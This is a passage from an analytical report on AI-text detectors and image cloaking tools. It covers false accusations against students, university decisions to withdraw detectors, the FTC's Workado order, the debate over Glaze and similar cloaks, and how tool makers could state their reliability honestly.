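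On 3 December, Adelphi's academic integrity officer notified Newby that he was responsible for a violation and had to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day, the professor emailed Newby to say that he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat a student as responsible by default. He encouraged Newby to object again. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later.

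A New York court that reviews a private university's discipline asks only whether the university acted without a sound basis or substantially broke its own rules. The judge found fault with Adelphi on four points:

- The professor's email had undermined the accusation, which left the finding without a valid basis.
- Adelphi hadn't let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, as its code of conduct promised.
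- The officer hadn't considered the results from the other two detectors.
- The officer who issued the finding also decided the appeal, so the appeal meant little.

The judge ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record, but made no finding about who wrote the essay, how accurate Turnitin was or whether the other detectors were more reliable. The judge faulted Adelphi for ignoring the other detectors' results. A university that had weighed them and still believed Turnitin would have been in a stronger position. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* incorrectly told viewers that the court had found he did not use AI to cheat, and that he had proved the work was his own.

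That limit matters to other students because a university could follow the opinion fully, by allowing an adviser, hearing the student's evidence and appointing a separate person for appeals, and still punish an innocent student because of a wrong score. The case is also weak evidence that detectors misjudge autistic writers, since the opinion doesn't discuss why the essay scored 100%.

### When a detector or checker misses a fake

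A missed AI essay harms people who will probably never find out. Suppose a course gives an A to the top 20 of its 100 students, and ten students who would otherwise have ranked lower hand in undetected AI essays that all earn an A. Ten honest students who would have received an A then get one grade lower, and none of them can tell that the AI essays are the reason. If the course has no fixed number of As, the honest students keep their grades, but employers can infer less about them from an A.

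The harm to honest students from competing with undetected AI essays depends on those essays earning good marks. Isley and colleagues found that AI-written admissions essays carried a penalty, which may have reduced the harm to honest applicants to the programme they studied. The harm may also depend on the subject and on how classmates' AI text is written. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram missed more AI rewrites in some academic fields than in others. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four open-source detectors on more than 200,000 texts and found that they more often missed AI text that imitated the writing of underrepresented groups.

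Whoever sets a detector's threshold decides how to divide the harm. Suppose students wrote 900 of 1,000 essays and AI wrote the other 100. At a high threshold, the detector wrongly flags 1 student essay and misses 30 AI essays. At a lower threshold, it wrongly flags 9 and misses 10. Lowering the threshold catches 20 more AI essays at the price of 8 more false flags. If F is the harm from a false flag and M the harm from a miss, the change is worthwhile only if:

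8F < 20M, or F < 2.5M

Judging by the ACU accounts, a false flag that leads to a formal accusation can easily do more than 2.5 times as much harm as a missed essay. If it leads only to a friendly conversation, it may do less. The school or the company makes this choice, but neither suffers F or M as a student does.

When a checker misses a fake image, the first person harmed is often the reader who believes it, though a wrong belief about a flood or a candidate may do that reader little harm. The person depicted can be harmed far more, even if they never used the checker. The miss can make this worse if the reader shares the picture and says it has been checked. View counts for a deepfake don't show how many people believed it or relied on a checker.

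### Artists and people who posted photos

Artists may lose commissions to cheap imitations whether their cloak fails or they never used one. Relying on a cloak adds only the harm they would otherwise have avoided through other precautions, such as keeping their best pieces offline. Researchers have measured very little of this harm. Shan and colleagues asked artists whether imitations looked convincing, and Hönig and colleagues asked paid raters a similar question. Neither study followed artists to see whether they lost work.

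Measuring how much artists lose when a cloak fails would be difficult. Image generators may be reducing demand for illustration in general, so a fall in an artist's income after the failure could be unrelated to it. A researcher would need to compare similar artists who did and didn't rely on cloaks, but the artists who use them may be those who already felt most at risk. A cheap first step would be to survey artists about what they posted because they trusted a cloak.

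A cloak has drawbacks even when it works. Its changes can be visible in the picture, and the artist has to process every new piece and redo old ones after an update.

When a cloak fails, the person who posted the cloaked photos may suffer no harm if nobody ever searches for them, but a single correct match could endanger someone hiding from a violent former partner. Fawkes's makers know roughly how many times people downloaded the tool, but not how many of the resulting photos are in a recognition database or how many have led to a match.

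When a face cloak works, it can also shift some of the risk to a stranger. In the earlier example, a recogniser that had only Ana's cloaked photo matched her street picture to a man called Ben. If the operator were a police force, officers might question Ben about something Ana had done. Like a wrongly flagged student, Ben would be harmed by a tool he never chose. This harm is possible rather than documented, and an operator with a strict matching threshold would more often get no name.

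### Who is liable

A wrongly accused student's most direct legal claim is usually against the school or university, because it made the decision. Turnitin wasn't a party to Newby's case. The company tells instructors not to punish a student based on its score alone, which helps place responsibility for a bad decision on the institution.

Software contracts often supply the product "as is", disclaim any guarantee that it will be accurate or free of errors, and cap what the company would have to pay a customer. Courts don't enforce every such clause, and consumer law in some countries restricts them. But for a student the larger obstacle is that the contract is between the company and the school. Even a generous guarantee of accuracy would normally protect only the school, so the student would need some other legal ground for suing the company.

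Claims against universities have mostly depended on procedure. The law firm Steptoe contrasts Newby's case with *Yang v. Neprash*, in which the University of Minnesota had expelled a doctoral student for allegedly using AI in an exam. The professor relied on differences from the student's earlier writing and on ideas the class hadn't covered, not on a detector. In October 2025 a federal court dismissed the claim because the student had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. Steptoe advises universities to treat a flag as a reason to follow up with the student, and to let students challenge a detector's reliability.

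Discrimination law offers another possible route. Northern Illinois University warns its teachers that detectors may raise problems under US laws on student privacy, disability, and discrimination by race or national origin. A student who brought a discrimination claim would probably want evidence that the particular detector treats their group unfairly. Public research is of limited help because it mostly covers free detectors, and tests of how commercial detectors treat different groups come largely from their makers.

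A student who wins in court can still lose money. Newby's family hired lawyers and waited 14 months from the accusation to the judgment. His petition also asked for his tuition, fees and costs. The judge cleared his record but denied every request the opinion didn't specifically address, which appears to include the request for money.

Users of cloaks have an even weaker claim against the maker. Glaze is free, and its makers warn artists that it isn't permanent, so an artist would struggle to show that they had promised lasting protection. A company that sells a cloak with a slogan about protecting "all your images" may be more exposed, since consumer law in many countries forbids misleading advertising. The artist could instead sue whoever copied her work, if she can find them. Copyright generally protects particular pictures rather than a style, so she would have a stronger case if they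 copied her pictures than if they made a new one in her style.

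## Deciding whether to release, recommend or withdraw a tool

People harmed by a failed cloak or a wrong flag can rarely recover their losses, so it matters whether anyone should offer these tools at all. Researchers have argued since 2021 about whether to offer cloaks. Universities have had to make the same decision about AI-text detectors, and several have switched theirs off.

### The dispute over cloaks

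Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that a face cloak could persuade very private people to post photos of themselves that they otherwise wouldn't. If the cloak then fails, they have less privacy than if nobody had released it. Hönig and colleagues make the same argument about art, writing that an insecure tool "may mislead artists to believe it is safe to release their work". They also point out that a cloak makes the picture look worse whether or not it protects the artist. They think the makers of a tool that gets a lot of press coverage should be exceptionally sure that it works.

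The team behind Glaze answers that antivirus software, firewalls and spam filters are valuable even though attackers sometimes get past them. Copying harms artists every day, so a cloak can do a lot of good before someone breaks it. The team believes most artists understand that the contest is ongoing and will cloak their pictures again after each update, and it thinks the critics underestimate how much effort artists will make.

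According to the reply, Hönig and colleagues also believe that nobody should release a tool that might later fail, and that "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all". But in their paper they argue only that perturbations can't protect artists reliably, that some artists may end up worse off, and that people should develop other kinds of protection. An artist could accept all three claims and still use Glaze.

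Glaze is closer to encryption than to antivirus software. Antivirus software can also miss an attack, and the owner can't get stolen files back, but an update protects the same computer from then on. An update to Glaze doesn't protect copies that strangers have already saved. Encrypted messages have a similar weakness, because an eavesdropper can store one today and read it once someone breaks the cipher. People still encrypt messages, partly because many secrets stop mattering after a few years.

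### When a weak cloak does more harm than good

The two sides may both be right, but about different people. Suppose an artist posts r₀ works without a cloak and r₁ with one. If each posted work carries the same risk and the cloak stops a share e of the misuse, harm falls only if:

r₁(1 − e) < r₀

Suppose e is 0.6 and the artist would have posted 20 works without a cloak. If she posts 40 cloaked works, she faces as much misuse as she would from 16 uncloaked ones (40 × 0.4), so harm falls by 20%. If she posts 60, the equivalent is 24 uncloaked works, and harm rises by 20%. She breaks even at 50 works, 2.5 times as many as she would have posted without a cloak. The break-even multiple is 10 for a cloak that stops 90% of misuse, but only 1.25 for one that stops 20%.

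The person Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe would have posted nothing without a cloak, so r₀ is zero. Only a perfect cloak could keep her exposure from rising. An illustrator who already has 200 pieces online is in a very different position, because a cloak is unlikely to make her post three times as much.

Going from no pictures online to a few adds much more risk than going from 200 to 250. Hönig and colleagues needed only 18 pictures to imitate a style, so an artist with hundreds online adds little risk of mimicry by posting more. For someone hiding their face, a single usable photo may be enough for a match.

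The value of e also depends on when the misuse happens. Suppose a cloak stops 90% of misuse in its first year and 10% in each of the next four. If copiers are equally active in all five years, e is 0.26, and harm rises once the artist posts more than 1.35 times as much. If half the misuse comes in the first year, e is 0.5, and she can post up to twice as much before harm rises. So the Glaze team's point about present harm is stronger if copiers mostly target new work.

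Artists also post work because it brings them commissions. Let b be the average benefit of posting one work, h the expected loss from misuse of an uncloaked work, and c the cost of cloaking it. The artist is better off with the cloak if:

r₁(b − c − (1 − e)h) > r₀(b − h)

Suppose, for illustration, that b is $50, h is $30 and c is $2, with e still at 0.6. The artist gains $400 by posting 20 uncloaked works and $2,160 by posting 60 cloaked ones. Her losses from misuse rise from $600 to $720, but the extra commissions are worth far more.

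Now suppose h is $130. Without a cloak she posts nothing, because she would lose $80 on each work. She believes the cloak stops 90% of misuse, so she expects to gain $35 per work and posts 60 works. It actually stops 60%, so she loses $4 per work, or $240 in total. If she had known the real figure, she would have kept the works offline and lost nothing.

Researchers have measured few of these terms. The survey figures in the table come from Shan and colleagues.

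| Term | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Works posted without a cloak, r₀ | Artists' plans in 2023. Of those who posted online, 53% expected to cut back or remove work, or had already done so |
| Works posted with a cloak, r₁ | No direct measurement |
| Share of misuse stopped, e | Laboratory tests of imitations, which don't show how many real copiers a cloak stops |
| Benefit of posting, b | Artists' opinions. Of those who expected to cut back, 55% thought it would significantly affect their careers |
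| Loss from misuse, h | Very little |
| Cost of cloaking, c | More than 92% of artists would accept the visible change |

Shan and colleagues presented Glaze as an alternative to two bad options, doing nothing and taking work offline. They therefore want artists to post more than they would without it. The critics consider that increase dangerous. Which view is right for a given artist depends mostly on e and h, the terms with the weakest evidence.

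### Whether protection makes people take more risks

The best-known experiments on this question concern privacy controls rather than cloaks. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein compare such controls to seat belts. They cite research finding that seat belts save fewer lives than their effectiveness would suggest, because people who wear them tend to drive more recklessly.

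In the first experiment, 132 students answered questions for a new campus networking site. The researchers told some of them that the site would publish everyone's profile, and the others that it would publish a random half of the profiles. Students in the random group faced less risk but had less control over what became public. They answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the other group.

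A second experiment, with 200 students, varied who could see the profiles. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if teaching staff as well as students could see the site. When publication was certain, adding the staff made much less difference. Brandimarte and colleagues think that control over publication had distracted students from who would read their answers.

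In the third experiment, 134 students answered questions about behaviour such as stealing and drug use. Some gave permission to publish just by answering, while others had to tick a box. The students who were given a box released more. In the two groups that had a single box for all their answers, every student ticked it. One of those groups also had boxes for gender, age and country of birth, and everyone in it ticked those too, although such details make a person much easier to identify.

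These results support the critics' claim that a feeling of control can make people reveal more, but they don't show that the extra exposure would outweigh the benefit of a cloak. If artists reacted as strongly to a cloak as the students did to control in the first experiment, they would post about 1.3 times as much, and a cloak that stopped more than 24% of misuse would still reduce harm. This estimate is rough, since the students were answering a survey and had no income at stake. The controls also didn't protect anyone from misuse after publication, whereas a cloak is meant to.

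*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports an online field experiment on why people who say they care about privacy still give away personal data. The experiment suggests that they do so because they are uncertain about the risk. If that also applies to cloaks, some people may post too much because they can't tell how well the cloak works, and better information might change what they do.

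In the most relevant survey of artists, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), 83% of 203 artists who share work online had taken some action because of AI-generated art. Of those, 71% used Glaze. Other common steps were posting less and posting lower-resolution copies. This suggests that many artists use a cloak alongside other precautions, which would reduce the danger the critics describe.

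It is weak evidence, though. The researchers recruited through artists' networks, where people worried about AI may be more likely to answer, and two of the researchers, Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao, helped make Glaze. They also didn't ask whether Glaze had led anyone to post more.

The survey also gives some support to the Glaze team's view that artists can accept imperfect protection. Artists mostly doubted that AI companies would obey robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages of a website automated visitors may collect. Even so, 47% of all respondents were interested in using it or already did. But people who know that a protection is imperfect can still overestimate how well it works.

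Counting artists' posts before and after a cloak's release wouldn't isolate the cloak's effect, because new image generators and changes to art websites also affect posting. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) warns against linking artists' choices to particular tool releases without careful statistics. A cloak's maker could run a better test by giving a new version to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers, and to the rest six months later. The difference in what the two halves posted during those six months would directly estimate r₁ compared with r₀.

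Until someone runs such a test, it seems reasonable to release an art cloak for illustrators who have to post anyway, if its makers keep testing it and publish the failures. Nobody should recommend a face cloak to a person who would be in danger if a stranger identified them. Staying offline is safer for that person, and the harm from one match could outweigh any benefit of posting. A maker that stops testing a tool should stop offering it as protection, which will at least keep new users from relying on it.

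### OpenAI's withdrawn classifier

The harm condition doesn't work for text detectors, because the student bears the risk of a tool the teacher chose. An early example is the detector OpenAI released to the public in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that the classifier caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones in a deliberately challenging set of English texts. At those rates, if AI had written one essay in ten, about three flags in four would be wrong. OpenAI told people not to rely mainly on the classifier for decisions, and said it was releasing the tool to find out "whether imperfect tools like this one are useful".

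On 20 July 2023, OpenAI took the classifier offline because of its low accuracy. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) described the withdrawal as quiet. OpenAI added a note to the top of the original announcement. A teacher who had used the classifier in March and didn't revisit that page might not have learned that OpenAI had withdrawn it.

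Releasing a weak tool to learn from its users is hard to defend when the risk falls on other people. OpenAI could have learned much the same by having teachers run its detector on essays whose authors were already known. Still, OpenAI did more than many makers have by publishing the detector's error rates at launch and withdrawing it within six months.

### Universities that switched detectors off

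Colorado State University decided not to turn on Turnitin's detector when the company launched it. *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* gives the university's three reasons, none of which is an error rate. Turnitin hadn't explained in enough detail how the detector reached its scores. Instructors couldn't turn the score off, so they would see one for every essay. The university also wanted time to prepare its staff instead of following the company's schedule.

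The lack of an explanation would matter even if the detector were very accurate. A plagiarism report shows the student's sentence next to the one it matches, so the student can dispute the match, perhaps by pointing to a quotation mark that the software missed. An AI score doesn't come with comparable evidence for the student to dispute.

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026 but kept the company's plagiarism checker. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, Vice Provost Davis (2026) lists six other research universities that ban the detector's use in misconduct cases: UC Berkeley, Colorado State, Indiana, Michigan State, Oregon State and Washington.

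WSU ran 148,547 pieces of work through the detector in autumn 2024. Davis estimates that a 1% false-positive rate would have meant about 1,485 wrong flags. Davis calculated this figure from the rate, not from known errors, and the calculation treats every piece as human-written. If AI had written a fifth of them, the same rate would give about 1,190. Davis says Turnitin claims a rate of 1–2%, and a 2% rate would double the estimate. Turnitin has elsewhere claimed a rate below 1%, which would lower it. Even a tenth of Davis's figure would be about 150 false flags in one term, so the imprecision doesn't weaken the argument much.

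According to the memo, a third of the AI cases before WSU's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because instructors had given no evidence beyond the detector's result. WSU already banned using a detector as the only evidence, but the boards enforced that rule only after the students had gone through a formal case. The figure doesn't show how many of those students had used AI.

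Davis also objects that instructors see the detector's report and students don't, so a student can't raise a problem before the instructor does. WSU could have asked for reports that students can see, but students who had used AI could then keep rewriting until the score fell.

### The case for keeping a detector

In WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a contributor passes on objections from some WSU instructors who wanted to keep Turnitin's AI detector. These instructors used a flag as a reason to look further, such as by comparing an essay with the student's earlier writing. They complained that WSU had justified the cancellation largely by citing a kind of misuse it already prohibited. They also wanted to see the data on student distress, and asked why the university was promoting AI products while removing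 a tool for catching the abuse of those products.

A flag can save a lot of time when a teacher uses it this way. Suppose AI wrote 40 of 200 essays and the teacher has time to examine 20 closely. If she picks at random, she will examine about four of the AI essays. If she picks from those flagged by a detector that catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others, she will examine about 19. A student who is wrongly flagged loses little if the teacher only reads some of the student's earlier work and then drops the matter.

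That only works if the teacher would drop the matter. A teacher who has seen a high score may read an ordinary change of style as confirmation, so her further evidence should be something that would have worried her without the flag, such as invented references or a student who can't explain the argument.

Switching the detector off doesn't stop teachers from suspecting students. Davis cites a study in which experts wrongly flagged 4% or more of human-written texts, a higher rate than Turnitin's. If instructors replace the detector with their own hunches, false suspicions could become more common. WSU says suspicion isn't enough for a finding either, but some instructors already broke the same kind of rule by submitting a detector score by itself.

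The choice should therefore depend on whether a school can enforce its rule before it accuses anyone. The office that receives misconduct reports could return any report that contains only a detector score, without opening a case. A school that does this reliably has a reasonable argument for keeping a good detector as one piece of evidence. If reports keep arriving with only a score, as they did at WSU, switching the detector off is the better decision because the written rule has already failed. The timing of a withdrawal also matters. WSU cancelled mid-semester, when its subscription came up for renewal, and the Faculty Senate acknowledged in its response that instructors should have had more notice.

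### What could replace these tools

Critics of cloaks mostly want legal protection instead. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call for laws that restrict facial recognition. Unlike a new cloak, a law could protect photos that an operator has already copied, for example by requiring the operator to delete them. But legislation is slow, and Shan and colleagues noted in 2023 that it is also hard to enforce across borders. The University of Chicago team hopes Glaze will protect artists until longer-term legal efforts take effect. Both sides want better laws, and they disagree mainly about what artists should do in the meantime.

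Opt-outs are available now, though few artists can use them well. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 59% of the artists had never heard of robots.txt. The researchers also examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that most of the popular hosting services didn't let artists edit the file. Squarespace offered a simple opt-out switch, but only 17% of the artists who used the service had turned it on.

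The switch can also give users false assurance. Squarespace told users that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", but the switch only added a request to robots.txt. In the researchers' tests, most large companies' training crawlers obeyed such requests, but ByteDance's and most of the crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants did not. Services that actively block crawlers gave stronger protection but still missed some.

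In *We tested Glaze art cloaking*, Spawning describes both cloaks and its own registry of artists' wishes as "opt-outs, of sorts". Spawning has a stake in this comparison because it offers the registry as an alternative. The two also deal with different people. A registry can influence a company that wants to respect artists' wishes, but not a stranger who saves 18 pictures by hand to imitate someone's style. Even an ignored opt-out may be useful, since several artists in the survey thought it could serve as evidence in a lawsuit.

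Licensing has so far been easier for large publishers. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular websites stopped telling OpenAI's training crawler to stay away. Many belonged to publishers, such as Condé Nast, that had announced deals with OpenAI. A single illustrator has little to bargain with, so artists would probably need to negotiate as a group. Artists do seem to want licensing, because many in Shan and colleagues' survey objected less to AI art itself than to companies using their work without permission or payment.

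For essays, Davis recommends redesigning assessment so that part of it is secure, and points to the University of Sydney, which separates secure assessments from those where students may use AI. Every student takes the supervised exam or has a conversation about their essay, so neither begins with an accusation. But WSU instructors said some online and writing-heavy courses can't move to in-person assessment. An oral exam may also put anxious students or second-language speakers at a disadvantage, and ten minutes with each of 150 students takes 25 hours.

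A teacher could instead pick 20 of the 150 students at random after each essay and discuss it with them, which would take under three and a half hours. A student who handed in five AI-written essays would then have about a 51% chance of having to discuss at least one of them. In an online course, these discussions can be held by video, although the teacher would need a way to make sure the student wasn't reading answers from a chatbot.

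## Telling users how far to rely on a tool

An artist about to post a cloaked picture and a teacher looking at a flagged essay both have to decide how much to trust a tool, usually with little to go on besides its maker's description. That description can be true but unhelpful. For example, "No detector is perfect" applies to every detector, so a teacher who reads it still doesn't know what to do about the essay.

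### What an honest statement contains

A good statement lets users work out what the tool is likely to do in their own case. That takes seven pieces of information.

- The promise and its limits, in terms that someone could test. An artist needs to know whether a cloak is meant to stop people from imitating her style, editing her pictures, or both.
- The opponents in the maker's tests. A cloak that spoils a careless copier's results may fail against one who spends ten minutes trying to remove it.
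- The date of the last test, and the version. Someone who reads "tested extensively" can't tell whether the test came before or after the latest removal method.
- Results for the people the tool serves worst, next to the average. They are the most likely to be hurt, and an average hides them.
- The meaning of a negative result. A watermark can show that a particular model produced a text, but a missing one can't show that a person wrote it. Similarly, an artist who finds no imitations of her work hasn't learned that her cloak works.
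- Anything that nobody can undo, such as the old cloak on copies that strangers have already saved.
- How users will hear of a break, and how soon.

Hao would also warn users that two detectors can disagree about the same essay, and an accused student may well point this out. Asking a chatbot whether AI wrote an essay is easy but, according to Hao, highly unreliable. Hao wants institutions to agree on shared rules for detectors and explain them to students, instead of leaving each instructor to decide. Students need that explanation because they may never see the detector maker's statement.

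### How an average can mislead an artist

Researchers usually compare cloaks by their average result over many artworks. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, measured how much the results vary from one artwork to another. They cloaked 300 artworks, from historical paintings to modern digital art, with six published methods at nine strengths. They then trained an image generator on one cloaked picture at a time and tested how well it imitated the style.

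Each cloaked picture got a score, where 0 means the generator did as well as one trained on the original and 1 means it did no better than one that had never seen the artwork. Five people looked at generated pictures and chose two thresholds. About half the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use at the lower threshold, and about four in five at the higher one.

The table gives the share of artworks that fell below each threshold on one measure of style. "One setting" means the same method and strength for every artwork. Within each row, both approaches had to stay under the same limit on average visible change.

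| Threshold | One setting, all artworks | One setting, hardest quarter | Chosen per artwork, all artworks | Chosen per artwork, hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of imitations unusable | 17.8% | 48.4% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Four in five unusable | 34.5% | 74.1% | 22.8% | 33.1% |

One cloak works for 82% of artworks overall, but it has only about an even chance of reaching the lower threshold for pictures in the hardest quarter, compared with about 92% for the rest. An artist who hears the 82% figure will probably feel fairly safe, and she can't tell from looking at her finished picture whether it is in the hardest quarter.

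The lower threshold isn't very demanding either. A picture can pass when half the imitations are still usable, and a copier who generates ten will very likely get at least one he can sell. Choosing settings for each artwork still helps a lot at the higher threshold, but a third of the hardest pictures don't reach it. The study's second style measure gave similar results at the lower threshold and better ones at the higher.

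### A forecast for one picture

The settings chosen for each artwork came from PATINA, a program that Kang and colleagues built to predict protection before anyone trains a generator. It measures features such as the artwork's texture and colour, applies a brief trial cloak with one method, and records how existing AI models respond to it. From these measurements, a small statistical model predicts the score for all 54 combinations of method and strength. PATINA picks the weakest combination predicted to pass, or warns the artist if there is none.

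One trial is enough because a picture that is hard to protect with one method tends to be hard to protect with the others. The process takes about a quarter of the computing needed to train one imitation. Testing all 54 combinations by training imitations would take more than 70 times as much computing as training one. PATINA also avoids altering pictures that are easy to protect more than necessary. To get 90% of the artworks past the lower threshold on the style measure in the table, it needed about half as much visible change as a single setting did.

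The forecast can also give false assurance. When Kang and colleagues checked this kind of prediction against real training runs, 12.8% of the artworks predicted to pass the lower threshold failed. The failure rate was 19.2% when they predicted from each method's average. It was 9.5% even when they trained a generator on the cloaked picture and looked at the result, because training is partly random and the next copier's run may produce a better imitation. So an artist who gets a good forecast should also hear that about one in eight pictures with such a forecast is poorly protected.

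PATINA helps much less against someone who tries hard to remove the cloak. Kang and colleagues repeated the test with every cloak at its strongest setting, using the removal method that had done best in the 2024 retest of Glaze. The best single cloaking method got 54% of the artworks past the lower threshold. PATINA's choices also got about 54% past it, so choosing a method for each picture gained nothing. PATINA warned about 48% of the artworks, but a third of those passed the threshold anyway, and 26% of those without a warning failed. The warnings are the artist's only benefit, and she could use them to decide which pictures to keep offline.

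Artists can't yet get such a forecast for Glaze, which wasn't among the six methods. The study also relied on versions of Stable Diffusion and on software to score the imitations. Kang and colleagues don't know whether the pattern holds for cloaks aimed at newer kinds of generator. Makers could act on the main finding without PATINA by publishing how results vary from picture to picture.

### What makers tell users now

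The team behind Glaze tells artists a good deal about its weaknesses. On the University of Chicago's main page about the tool, the team warns that the changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, and links to papers that attack Glaze. But the page gives no success rates and no date for the last test. It also has plenty of reassurance for an artist who wants to feel safe. Before listing the risks, the team says that taking a screenshot, cropping, compressing or adding noise won't break Glaze. Even among the risks, it says it believes Glaze is "the strongest tool for artists to protect against style mimicry".

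As of July 2026, the page listed two known attacks, the later one from June 2024. It left out LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues had shown in 2025 to work on Glaze. The team may have reasons to doubt that result, as it did with one of the attacks it lists, but artists who haven't heard of LightShed can't take it into account when deciding how far to rely on Glaze.

The download page for Nightshade (2024) has a better warning because artists can act on it immediately, unlike a general caution about risk. The team tells artists whose style someone might imitate not to post pictures treated with Nightshade without also using Glaze. MediaNama (2024) reported a second warning from the developers, that Nightshade is unlikely to stay effective over long periods. The newest release listed on the download page dates from April 2024, more than a year before LightShed's detector identified nearly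 all Nightshade images.

The table sets these statements beside what the makers of three checking tools tell their users.

| Tool | What the maker tells users | A mistake they could still make |
|---|---|---|
| Glaze | It isn't permanent and does little for styles that models already know | Thinking it works about equally well for everyone else |
| Nightshade | It probably won't last, and artists at risk of imitation should add Glaze | Thinking companies can't recognise the pictures |
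| Turnitin | It wrongly flags less than 1% of documents, and a score alone shouldn't lead to action | Reading "100%" as certainty |
| GPTZero | How probable each label is, with test results for English learners and students with disabilities | Thinking the probability allows for how common AI use is in their class |
| Google's watermark check | No watermark means Google's AI didn't make the file, though many alterations can hide the mark | Taking an unmarked picture for a real one |

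GPTZero comes closest to reporting results for the users it might serve worst, although those results come from its own test. OpenAI's checker handles negative results better than Google's. A maker could write a fairly good statement of how far to rely on its tool by borrowing from other makers' statements.

### The Workado case

A maker that overstates its tool's accuracy can also break the law. In August 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against misleading advertising, finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate.

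According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado didn't build or train the model behind the detector. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis, trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and put it online for anyone to use. Workado offered it to marketers, students and other writers, eventually with a $49 monthly subscription, and claimed it could also recognise text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4. The company never tested it on text from those models or on the kind of writing its customers submitted. It also advertised the detector as good enough to flag human writing that sounded robotic.

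Workado's 98.3% figure came from the students' test on academic text. In the students' own results for other writing, the model's best accuracy on a mix of human and AI text was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI texts.

When the FTC announced the case, it called 53% the accuracy rate, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53% was the share of AI texts the model caught, not its overall accuracy. A coin toss would catch AI texts about as often, but it would also wrongly flag half of all human texts. If the students' two figures came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones. A student accused because of such a detector would need to know how often it wrongly flags human texts, which neither Workado's figure nor the FTC's gives.

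Even a true figure of 98% could have misled a teacher. If AI wrote only 20 of a school's 1,000 essays, and a detector correctly classified 98% of the AI essays and 98% of the human ones, about half the essays it flagged would be human-written.

Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Workado may not claim that a detector works unless the company has reliable and sufficiently recent evidence. It must keep its test data, records of how it excluded training texts from the tests, and any results that contradict its claims. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order includes no fine or refund.

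Workado also had to email its subscribers, in wording the FTC supplied, that the FTC had found no proof for the 98% claim. The email omits both the 74.5% and the 53.2% figures, so an editor who had rejected a freelancer's article because of a score still couldn't work out how far to distrust that score. The freelancer wouldn't get the email, because they weren't a subscriber.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish the detector's effectiveness on its website. The FTC declined because it thought the order already protected consumers. The order can stop Workado from making false claims, but Workado can comply by publishing no accuracy figure, so users may still not know how accurate the detector is.

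It's uncertain how often the FTC will bring cases like this. In December 2025, it set aside an order against another AI company, Rytr, partly because it thought the order unduly burdened innovation. The FTC said it would focus on fraud instead, which could still include invented accuracy figures.

### Whether people understand the warnings

Even a complete statement fails if readers come away with the wrong idea. Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Your Secrets Are Safe*, using the notices that web browsers display about private browsing, a mode that stops the browser from keeping a record of the session on the user's device. Like a cloak, private browsing protects people from some observers but not others, and they usually can't see when it has failed.

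The researchers showed each of 460 people one of 13 notices. Twelve came from the desktop and mobile versions of six popular browsers, and the other was a control. Participants then answered questions about what would happen in twenty situations. The Register (2018) reported that 56.3% wrongly thought that private mode would keep their searches out of their Google history even if they logged in to Google, about 40% that it stopped websites from tracking their location, and 27% that it gave better protection against malware.

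Wu and colleagues concluded that the browsers' notices failed to correct most of the misconceptions tested. People who had read certain notices were even more likely to hold some misconceptions, including about tracking by employers and governments. The researchers recommended more explicit explanations and, according to Science News' *Private web browsing doesn’t mean no one is watching*, advised companies to avoid sweeping promises such as Opera's "your secrets are safe". The same advice would rule out a slogan about protecting "all your images".

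These results may not carry over exactly to cloaks. An artist whose income depends on a cloak has more reason to read carefully than someone answering an online survey, but she may also have more reason to hope that it works. Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art* describes Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator who watched would-be clients leave her waiting list and use AI images that often resembled her own paintings. Someone in that position might understandably pay more attention to a tool's possible benefits than to its limits.

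Evidence from schools suggests that people can also understand a warning and ignore it. Washington State University and Turnitin had both told instructors not to bring misconduct cases based only on a detector's score. Some did so anyway, and a clearer help page probably wouldn't have stopped them.

A warning is more likely to work if it appears when someone is about to make the mistake. A watermark checker could add "This picture may still be AI-made" whenever it reports "No watermark found." An AI-text detector could require the teacher to record a reason for suspicion other than the score before producing a report for a misconduct case. Some teachers would type anything to get past that step, but the school would then have a record of what they typed.

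### Telling people about a break

When researchers find a way to defeat a tool, the news has to reach its maker and then its users. If the tool is a detector, the news also has to reach the people those users have judged with it.

The first part went well in the 2024 retest of Glaze. Hönig and colleagues had warned the Glaze team privately, and version 2.1 was due out the day the team posted its public reply. Artists who used the web version were to get it within the week.

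The update helps only artists who hear about it and cloak their pictures again. In September 2026, Glaze's home page had a news item about changes in version 2.1 "to resist a new attack", with a link to more information. An artist who had cloaked her portfolio with version 1.1 would have to follow the link to learn that her existing pictures were at risk. Glaze also has an email list, but she would have to join it. The desktop program already contacts the university to check for updates, so the team could use that check to show her a warning without collecting her pictures or email address.

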